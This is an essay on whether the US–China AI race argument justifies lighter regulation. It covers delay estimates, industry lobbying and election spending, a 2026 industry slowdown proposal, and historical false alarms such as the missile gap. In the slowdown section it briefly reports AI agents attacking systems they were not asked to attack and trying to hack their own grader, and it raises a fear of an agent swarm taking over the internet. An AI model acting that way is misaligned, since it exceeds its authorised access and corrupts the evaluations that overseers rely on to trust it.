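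His figures can be turned into time. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and computing power grows at a steady percentage rate, then a rule that adds a fraction *c* to the cost of training sets a developer back by:

(12 to 24 months) × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

For an extra 2%, the logarithm is about 0.0086 and the loss is three to six days. This loss does not depend on the size of the lead. It is a larger share of a shorter lead, but would still be only 2% to 3% of a six-month lead.

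The result would be similar if Alexander had overestimated the cost of training. Tests costing $25 million would add 2.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and delay it by four to eight days. The burden becomes serious only for much cheaper models. A model that barely met SB 1047's threshold of $100 million would cost 25% more, equivalent to a delay of five to ten weeks. That is a good reason to exempt small developers, but the American lead does not depend on them.

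Selling chips to China could shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that one proposed change in export rules would cut the American advantage in computing power to about 2 to 1. By the same formula, a drop to that level from 10 to 1 would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. He therefore finds it odd that David Sacks opposed safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen export controls. Sacks would answer that chip sales build a different kind of lead by increasing the share of the world that uses American technology.

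### Assumptions less kind to regulation

Alexander includes delay in his 1%, but it should be treated separately, because a company can raise more money to pay for tests but can't recover a month spent waiting. His estimate could also be too low. He considers the possibility that ten rules each add 10% to the cost of training, which would roughly double it.

| Assumption | Time lost | Share of a six-month lead |
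|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to the cost of training | 3–6 days | 2–3% |
| Each of 50 states requires its own $25 million of tests on a $25 billion model | 8–15 days | 4–8% |
| Rules add 10% | 15–30 days | 8–17% |
| Each of 50 states adds 1%, with no overlap | 2–4 months | 35–70% |
| Rules double the cost | 4–7 months | 60–120% |
| Developers stop for a month to wait for approval | 1 month | 17% |
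| Developers stop for six months to wait for a licence | 6 months | 100% |

The fourth row shows the worst case for a patchwork of state laws. It is unlikely, because a company could show the same test results to several states, and most states have no reason to write their own rules for a handful of developers in California. Contradictory laws would be worse than duplicate ones. If one state required what another forbade, a company would have to build separate versions of its model or leave one of the markets, and a bigger testing budget would not help. The risk of such conflicts is a good argument for a single national standard, but it doesn't show that the standard should be weak.

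The last two rows assume that developers can do nothing useful while they wait. However, they can run many of the tests before training ends and start on the next model during the review. If a rule delays only the release, customers would have to wait, but the company could keep using the model for its own research, which would lose little time.

A rule that required approval before training, or before a company used a model internally, would reduce the US lead much more because the delays would add up. If each new model were delayed by a month and Chinese developers faced no such wait, a six-month lead would be gone after six models. A review as long as the American one for new drugs would take longer than the entire current lead, even by the higher estimates of around nine months.

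### What Chinese developers must do

In January 2025 Sacks wrote that Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and answered, "Obviously not." But China's rules on generative AI had been binding since August 2023.

Under those rules, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must file details of their algorithms and pass a security assessment, and the output must respect "core socialist values". Other rules, from 2022, cover recommendation algorithms and the labelling of synthetic media. American federal law requires no comparable approval before release.

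The rules slowed companies down at first. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months after unveiling it in March 2023, a delay that Chinese media blamed on the security assessment. The rules took effect five months after the unveiling, so Baidu probably spent much of the delay waiting for officials to finish writing them. Once the paperwork became standard, most leading models cleared the process within weeks, according to Abiri. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

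Beijing also softened its rules to help its companies compete, though it kept the controls on political content. The first draft would have required a licence for every service and made companies guarantee that the output was true. Officials dropped both demands, and Reuters called the final version "far less onerous". Angela Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri quotes, argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage over their Western competitors.

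The Chinese and American rules are hard to compare directly because China's apply to products for the public and are largely about content, while SB 53 applies only to the biggest developers and is about catastrophic risks. Chinese companies also have to wait for permission to release a model, which SB 53 does not require. Chinese labs have still stayed within months of American ones, so an industry can evidently stay competitive under an approval process that takes a few weeks. They might have been closer without it, but their shortage of chips makes that impossible to tell.

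### Which rules could affect the lead?

Requirements to test, publish and report cannot plausibly decide the race if they delay the largest developers by a few days. Some might lengthen the lead. SB 53, for example, requires companies to describe how they protect their model weights from theft. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, a rule that delayed developers by three to six days would make up for that delay by making such a theft only two or three percentage points less likely. SB 53 may not reduce the risk that much, because a company can describe its security without improving it.

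Rules for the people who use AI could matter more if, as some people think, the country that spreads AI most widely will win. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks China is most likely to win in applications, and he worries that such duties will lead small organisations to avoid AI, though he gives no figure for this effect. Rules that make AI more trustworthy might instead speed up its spread, if distrust holds Americans back. In a survey cited in *Regulate or Compete?*, 78% of Chinese people but only 35% of Americans agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks.

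Only rules that stop work for months could use up the whole lead. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed pausing AI development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it, which could easily take more than six months. A pause that also bound China would not use up the lead in this way, and Alexander notes that most people who discuss a pause want it to be mutual.

How much the Senate negotiators' proposal would delay AI development depends on details they have not settled. Blocking one dangerous model would delay only that model. If every advanced model had to go through government tests first, the delay would depend on the length of the queue, and an agency with too few experts could turn a modest requirement into a wait of several months. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the testers enough money and a fixed deadline, as it did for the reviewers of new drugs.

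## Who promotes the argument, and does it serve their interests?

A company has a financial reason to use the race argument against a rule that would cost it a lot of money, even if the rule would hardly affect America's lead over China. The AI Now Institute describes how the race argument grew from an occasional talking point into an institutional position that industry, the military and the government promote together.

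*When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim dated April 28, 2026, traces how the technology industry has used the race argument to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu's article for Transformer is largely based on the paper and relies mostly on public evidence. Lu compares executives' statements to Congress, essays and paid advertisements with what their companies wanted at the time, and also looks at donations, government contracts and officials' previous jobs. The article draws on press reports for a few private conversations, and on China specialists to explain how Beijing's plans differ from the American story about them.

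This method works well for finding out who used the argument and when. It starts from cases in which companies mentioned China, so it can't show how often the same companies lobbied without doing so. It also reveals little about what anyone believed. Lu accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns" and thinks others want contracts, looser rules or a return on their investments.

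### What each group wants

| Promoters | What they ask for | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Power, public money and fewer state laws; Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls | Lower costs, less legal risk, weaker Chinese competitors |
| Chipmakers | Freedom to export | Sales in China and elsewhere |
| Defence contractors | Faster military use of AI | Government contracts |
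| Investors | Fewer rules, more data centres and power stations | More valuable holdings |
| Officials | Authority and budgets for AI programmes | Influence, and sometimes success for a past or future employer |
| Think tanks and foundations worried about catastrophe | Export controls and better security at the labs | Influence, grants, and policies they believe in |

The companies' interests often conflict. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, but they help Anthropic, because its Chinese competitors get fewer chips. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed strengthening the controls. But these companies share an interest in having Washington treat AI as a matter of national importance.

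Defence contractors were among the first to promote the race argument. In 2017 the military consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in The Atlantic. They wrote that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and that the contest was at least as important as the space race.

Investors took up the argument too. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2024 his firm paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm owns shares in many AI start-ups, so it would gain from lighter rules whether or not that warning was right.

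Leopold Aschenbrenner made the race argument in *Situational Awareness*, which called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and electricity supply. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund of the same name. Transformer reports that the fund is said to manage more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. Those companies would probably do well if the government took his advice, which gives him a financial reason to persuade other people of his forecast. But the fund is also a sign that he believes the forecast himself, since it would lose money if demand for computing power collapsed.

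### Officials from industry and officials from think tanks

Several people who shaped Trump's AI policy had ties to companies with a stake in it. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer describes David Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. Vice President JD Vance once worked for an investment firm owned by Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

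Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also donated $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Sam Altman and Alex Karp personally. These eight donations made up about 3% of the record $239 million the fund raised. They may have given the donors access to the administration, but they did not reliably lead to policies the donors wanted. Three months after the inauguration, the administration halted Nvidia's H20 sales to China.

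According to Transformer, WIRED traced much of the work on the Biden administration's 2022 export controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Chhabra later joined Anthropic. In December 2025, he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough (Chhabra, 2025).

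Chhabra favored chip controls before he worked for a company that benefits from them, so his salary can't be the original reason for his view. More likely, his view helped him get the job. Kratsios and Krishnan may also have been sincere. A government that wants AI expertise will find most of it in companies and a few think tanks, and the people it hires will usually bring their opinions.

### Who pays the critics?

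Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has funded people on several sides of this debate. It supported CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer and funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu is a resident journalist.

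The same foundation has therefore funded both research groups that promoted chip controls and a publication that criticizes the reasoning behind them. It evidently does not require everyone it funds to take the same position on China. But its grants could influence which worries get attention, because it focuses more on global catastrophes than on problems such as electricity prices. Hashim edits Transformer and co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, so the article and the paper should count as one investigation.

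Other critics have interests too. Gilad Abiri, who argues that deregulation won't keep America ahead, teaches at a Chinese university. The Campaign Legal Center, which has studied the AI industry's political spending, campaigns for tighter election finance laws, so it has reason to pick striking examples. Anyone who discounts what Jensen Huang says because he sells chips should be equally wary of these critics, and the sensible response in each case is to check the figures.

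### The money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

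Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, put the sector's total spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars by July. Leading the Future and a newer group, Innovation Council Action, wanted a single national framework to override state laws and the defeat of lawmakers who pushed for tougher rules. The industry again cited competition with China.

Meta has one super PAC that tries to influence AI policy in California and another that supports state candidates who share the company's views. It also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television ads about the race with China in 2025. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Viewers who knew only the group's name could easily have missed that a company facing those laws was funding it.

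Anthropic has funded the other side of the argument about regulation. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that favors stronger AI safeguards. According to Stan, the group may spend the money only on policy education. That should keep Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements, though it could free other donors' money to pay for them.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 29, 2026) counted more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. The donors it names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. It compares their methods to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign against regulation. The total is a useful measure of how much the industry cares, but not all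 of the money went to stopping regulation, because Anthropic and Leading the Future want different laws.

The sums are small compared with what the companies could gain. The Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. A favourable law that raised the value of just one of them by 0.1% would add about $1 billion, more than five times the whole $180 million. A company could reasonably spend this much even if it thought it was unlikely to change the law.

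It is harder to tell what the money achieved. The donors backed sympathetic candidates in both parties, so the Democrats' victory in November was not in itself a defeat for the donors. Their candidates' win rate does not settle the question either, because a committee can raise it by supporting people who were going to win anyway. A better measure is whether Congress passes the preemption law they want, which it had not done by early December. But the spending may also have discouraged lawmakers from proposing stricter rules, an effect that voting records would not show.

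### What a motive can and can't prove

A claim can be true even if whoever makes it gains when others believe it. Nvidia's profits don't disprove its claim that export controls help Huawei, and Anthropic's competition with Chinese labs doesn't disprove its claim that chips are China's main weakness. Refuting either claim requires evidence about Huawei's production or the labs' computing power.

A motive does affect how far to trust someone's word when there is nothing else to go on. A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it had the claim been false. In terms of odds:

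odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of saying it if true ÷ chance of saying it if false)

Suppose an executive who wants faster permits would warn about China nine times out of ten, whether or not the claim was true. The warning should then make a listener neither more nor less confident in the claim. If the executive would instead give the warning nine times out of ten when the claim was true and only three times out of ten when it was false, a listener who started at even odds should move to three to one in the claim's favor.

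Readers can check much of the race argument without trusting the people who promote it. Epoch AI could estimate Huawei's computing power at Horinger from outside, and independent companies test Chinese models. The speaker's motive matters more when a claim has no source, as with Alexandr Wang's figure for Chinese government spending.

### Telling belief from salesmanship

When people keep making an argument even though it hurts their own interests, that is one sign they believe it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions, wherever the company operates. Chhabra said that no other leading AI company had done this. Anthropic gave up paying customers, which is some evidence that it believes what it says about China. But the ban also benefits Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese competitors to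 train their models on Claude's answers, which weakens that evidence.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defines winning the race as having the world run on American technology, so the policy he thinks is good for the country is nearly always good for Nvidia's sales. He may believe what he says, but his statements are weak evidence of that, because an opportunist in his position would say the same things.

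In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman privately warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one official's judgment, and Altman may have believed a rumour, but nine years later there is no good public evidence of such a project. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so even a laboratory without shareholders can have a reason to exaggerate a threat, because it needs money for research.

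Another warning sign is a position that changes when the speaker's interests do. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as an attempt to court the Chinese government. Two years later, when Congress was considering privacy rules, he presented Chinese companies as a threat. The change looks opportunistic, though opinion in Washington had also changed after Beijing published its AI plan. In August 2026 he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Export controls are the most direct way to slow those rivals, yet a trade association that represents Meta has resisted stronger ones. Trade associations don't always speak for every member, so what Meta's own lobbyists have said about the controls would be better evidence.

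Money can give the race argument influence even when the people making it are sincere. Investors prefer founders who think their technology will decide the fate of nations, and committees invite witnesses who have built something. As a result, people who believe in the race end up with larger companies and more invitations to testify than people who don't.

### The heads of the labs ask to slow down

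In January 2026, Dario Amodei thought that slowing AI down was impossible because autocracies would keep developing it if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). He publicly changed his mind on September 12, after a week in which Anthropic employees had warned that AI could lead to human extinction.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research so much that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

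He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
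3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, supported the proposal the same day. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed it too.

### What Amodei's plan says about China

Amodei kept the race argument but rejected the conclusion people usually draw from it. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the third step as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still thought stopping AI development altogether was infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI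 first".

Amodei still accepts that China is a serious rival and that the American lead is valuable, but he no longer thinks America has to go as fast as it can to protect that lead. He changed his mind because he had come to think that the danger of accidents was greater and closer, and neither of his two reasons was about China.

Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but most estimates put Chinese models only three to nine months behind. If Chinese labs kept up their current pace, they could catch up before the extra time ran out. His plan therefore depends on chip controls slowing Chinese labs, an agreement with Beijing, or the labs slowing down because they would have fewer American advances to copy.

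In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also asks why the quality of models should matter more than factories, energy, engineers and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he adds, it would be unwise to assume the United States could still control it.

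### The president says no

Trump answered with a simple version of the race argument, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and adding that America was ahead of China and would stay there. The Irish Times' *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (2026) reports that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. House Speaker Mike Johnson and others also warned that slowing down would let China win. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sided with the president.

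Trump's two claims about the race are hard to reconcile. If whoever wins AI wins everything, even a small risk of losing might justify hurrying. But a country safely ahead of all its rivals can give up some of its lead to develop AI more carefully.

Unlike the other technology leaders, Huang opposed the slowdown. Sacks refused to support the antitrust relief that the companies might have needed. Competitors can face serious penalties under American antitrust law for agreeing to limit what they produce, and a promise by the leading labs to improve their models more slowly could look very much like such an agreement.

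The administration was less hostile to specific measures than Trump's posts suggested. By November it had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. He also wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A president can reject a slowdown and still accept inspectors, because inspections don't necessarily delay development.

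### Was the slowdown itself a sales pitch?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) similarly urged people to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it become a cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

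AI companies could benefit from a slowdown in several ways. The leading company might like a rule that makes it harder for others to overtake it. A warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet is also a signal to investors that the product is extremely powerful. Every large developer could also save money. Leading models are very expensive to develop, and a company that cuts this spending alone will probably lose customers to a competitor with a better model. If all the labs cut back together, none of them falls behind. Cartels work the same way, so officials have good reason to be careful about antitrust relief even if they trust everyone involved.

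Anthropic's caution also helps it hire people. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He presents this as a way to make competitors behave better, and it may well work. But because looking careful helps Anthropic recruit, its commitments are less of a sacrifice than they seem.

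On the other hand, a company whose research is accelerating would normally have the most to lose from a limit on the pace of development. Anthropic made the first commitment without waiting for its competitors, although Puel calls these unilateral measures modest. In November Amodei went further and proposed a federal law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace. He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. If the limits are strict enough to delay a profitable model, obeying them will be much better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than proposing them.

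The timing of Amodei's change of mind is consistent with both concern about danger and commercial interest. Between January and September, the evidence of danger grew, in his view, and Anthropic became more commercially successful. Which explanation people accept will depend on whether they trust him.

### How well do interests explain what happened?

The heads of four leading AI developers supported a slowdown even while the president was telling them to keep going. They would not have done so if AI companies talked about China only because they want to go faster, which is the simplest version of the critics' theory. The theory fits Nvidia better. Labs that train fewer large models will probably buy fewer chips, so a chipmaker would be expected to object to a slowdown, and Huang did.

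Critics can defend the theory by saying that the developers' interests had changed, and that they now wanted protection more than speed. That may be true, but Anthropic would gain from a slowdown by staying in first place, while OpenAI and xAI would gain time to catch up. Critics could also have found a selfish motive if all three had refused, so the theory doesn't predict much. To make it useful, they would have to specify in advance what each company would do.

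The theory also doesn't easily explain the administration's response. Trump's advisers had close ties to the industry, and the companies' leaders had donated to his inauguration. If the White House did whatever large AI developers wanted, it would have welcomed their proposal. Other parts of the industry may have had more influence, since chipmakers and venture capitalists had reasons to want development to continue at full speed. But Trump could also have rejected the slowdown because he believed what he wrote, or because he had promised American dominance and didn't want to appear to back down.

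By September the race argument no longer depended on the labs that had helped spread it. Altman had warned officials about China for years, and when he supported slowing down, politicians used much the same warning against the idea. An argument can serve a company's interests at first, then constrain the company once other people believe it.

Interests still explain a good deal about particular requests, such as who wants chip exports allowed and who wants them banned, but much less about whether someone thinks AI is dangerous. OpenAI's future conduct will be a useful test, because its president, Brockman, helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC that fights state AI laws, while its chief executive, Altman, has endorsed a slower pace. The two positions are compatible if both men want one strict national law. If Leading the Future opposes a federal bill that contains the limits Altman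 endorsed, and Brockman keeps funding the PAC, the endorsement will look much more like salesmanship.

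## Were earlier warnings about a foreign rival's lead accurate?

American officials, companies and candidates have warned before that a rival was about to take the lead in a decisive technology. Some of those warnings were badly wrong. In other cases the rival did better than American experts had expected. A few famous cases are useful mainly for seeing how the errors arose and what it took to correct them. They can't show how often such warnings are right, partly because historians write more about spectacular errors than about sound forecasts.

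### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik in October. That December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The Soviets had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961.

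The agencies had lowered their forecast by February 1960, but not nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, set the new figures beside the number of launchers that the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
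| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs to an earlier scare about bombers, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. At a Moscow air display in 1955, American observers counted 28 long-range Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. The analysts also believed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. CIA economists then studied tail numbers in photographs and found that the factory made Bisons in batches of five, not ten. This discredited the bomber forecast, but after Sputnik the Air Force analysts essentially reused the same number for ICBMs.

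By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, thought six was far too few for a country about to field hundreds of missiles. He took the matter to his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions. In the *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington pointed out that the United States would have test-fired about 100 Atlases by the time it had 64 ready for use.

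Symington and Lanphier were right that the count of missile tests contradicted the forecast, but they drew the wrong conclusion. Symington told President Eisenhower that the CIA must be missing tests, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Eisenhower was sceptical because he remembered the mistake about the bombers. The count was in fact about right, and the forecast was wrong. An intelligence committee that examined Lanphier's higher count suspected that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

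### Who gained from the missile gap?

Warnings that the Soviet Union led the United States in missiles were wrong. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap. Yet *The Growing Missile Gap* reported that the columnist Joseph Alsop had published figures giving the Soviets 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 against 70 American ones. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, then running for president, said the Soviets would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. A large Soviet missile force would have justified a large American one, with more money for the Air Force and more orders for Convair. The supposed gap also gave Democrats a way to attack President Eisenhower, a popular general, on defense.

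Kennedy may have believed what he said. Day's *Of myths and missiles* recounts that Allen Dulles, the CIA director, briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles during the campaign. But the CIA's own forecasts were still much too high. Most senators had heard only the Air Force's figures and knew nothing of the U-2, the secret spy plane that had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956. Eisenhower could not release his best evidence without revealing the plane.

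Analysts at RAND were also poorly informed. The CIA stopped giving its forecasts to contractors after 1958, so RAND relied on the Air Force, which paid for much of its work. The strategists tried to be cautious by working out what would happen if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles. They didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

Army and Navy analysts had the lowest forecasts, and colleagues dismissed them as self-serving, since a smaller Soviet threat would leave more of the defense budget for soldiers and ships. The forecasts did serve the analysts' interests, but rejecting them for that reason would have meant rejecting the most accurate ones, although even these were too high.

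Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gained too. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. He later told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. A rival's boasts can therefore look like independent confirmation of a warning, even though the rival also benefits when people believe it.

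### What the satellites changed

U-2 spy planes could not photograph enough of the Soviet Union to prove that missiles were absent, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Before then and for some time afterwards, people who expected a large missile force could say it was in places nobody had photographed. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

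In August 1960 an American satellite called Corona returned its first film. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year, better pictures showed that many suspected missile bases were not missile bases and that others were still under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax.

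In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961). They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, because they were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. The earlier forecasters had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would want that many.

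Forecasts also improved with better evidence. The agencies now expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the true number was 91. The Air Force still expected 250, partly because it treated the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as evidence of "a substantial ICBM capability".

The false alarm had lasting effects. In response to the Soviet successes of 1957, the US government started or sped up about a dozen weapons programmes at once and paid for new science courses and student aid. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s. Penkovsky had warned that the Soviets would eventually have many ICBMs, and around 1970 they did overtake the United States in number. By then each country could destroy the other many times over. It is hard to say how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one, because Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred missiles from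 the start.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. These were meant to use many processors at once, draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and eventually understand ordinary speech and pictures. The government spent more than $400 million on the project.

Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan might dominate computing, and called for a national response. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped found two companies that sold expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He was well placed to judge the Japanese plan, but he also stood to gain if it alarmed Americans.

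That October DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA planned to spend $600 million on it in the first five years and eventually spent about $1 billion over ten. The agency aimed to develop machine intelligence and demonstrate it with a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders run a battle. The Japanese project helped DARPA's leaders make their case to Congress, although they also had military reasons for wanting the money. American computer companies formed a joint research venture, and in 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risks of such ventures.

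By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built working parallel computers, but few companies wanted them. Ordinary chips had improved so quickly that specialized machines were no longer worth their price, and the ministry offered the project's software for free. DARPA did not get its thinking machines either. Its vehicle could follow a road on a test course but was far from useful in battle, and the agency cut back its AI work in the late 1980s. DARPA's funding did help develop parallel computing, which became important later.

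Unlike the missile gap, Japan's project was real. The government had published its goals and budget, and it was working toward those goals. But people who gave the warning wrongly assumed that a determined government with a plan would succeed, when nobody yet knew how to build what the plan described. People who worried about Japanese memory chips in the same years were right. Japanese companies overtook American ones in that market in the 1980s, and Intel left it in 1985. The chip companies were making a known product more cheaply and reliably, which was much more likely to succeed than inventing machine intelligence on schedule.

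### When the rival was ahead of the forecast

In July 1949 CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949, almost four years before the date the analysts thought most likely. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion a few days later. On September 20 the CIA circulated a report that still gave the old dates. President Truman announced the test three days later.

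The analysts had underestimated how quickly the Soviets could obtain uranium and how much they had learned from spies in the American bomb project. Pride may also have played a part. Kaplan writes that a head of naval intelligence, who had worked on the wartime project, refused for many years to believe that the Soviets had set off a bomb, because he couldn't imagine them matching what he and his colleagues had done. His office was sceptical about Soviet missiles for the same reason, and on that question it happened to be closer to the truth.

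Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares America's present position in AI to its monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949. If the comparison holds, it is a warning against complacency, since the leader may be the last to notice that its rival has caught up. But the end of the monopoly did not bring Soviet domination, which suggests that a rival can catch up years earlier than expected and still gain much less than the leader feared.

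Chinese manufacturers have also surprised people who underestimated them. In 2011 Elon Musk laughed in a television interview when asked about competition from the Chinese carmaker BYD. In 2025 BYD sold more fully electric cars than Tesla. Also in 2011, the American arm of the German company SolarWorld led a complaint that subsidized Chinese solar panels were destroying American manufacturers. The company plainly wanted protection from its competitors, but it was right about where the market was heading. China now has more than 80% of the world's capacity at each main stage of making solar panels.

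The warning about Chinese solar panels was correct, but the tariffs the United States put on them from 2012 did not restore the American industry's position. SolarWorld's parent company filed for insolvency in 2017.

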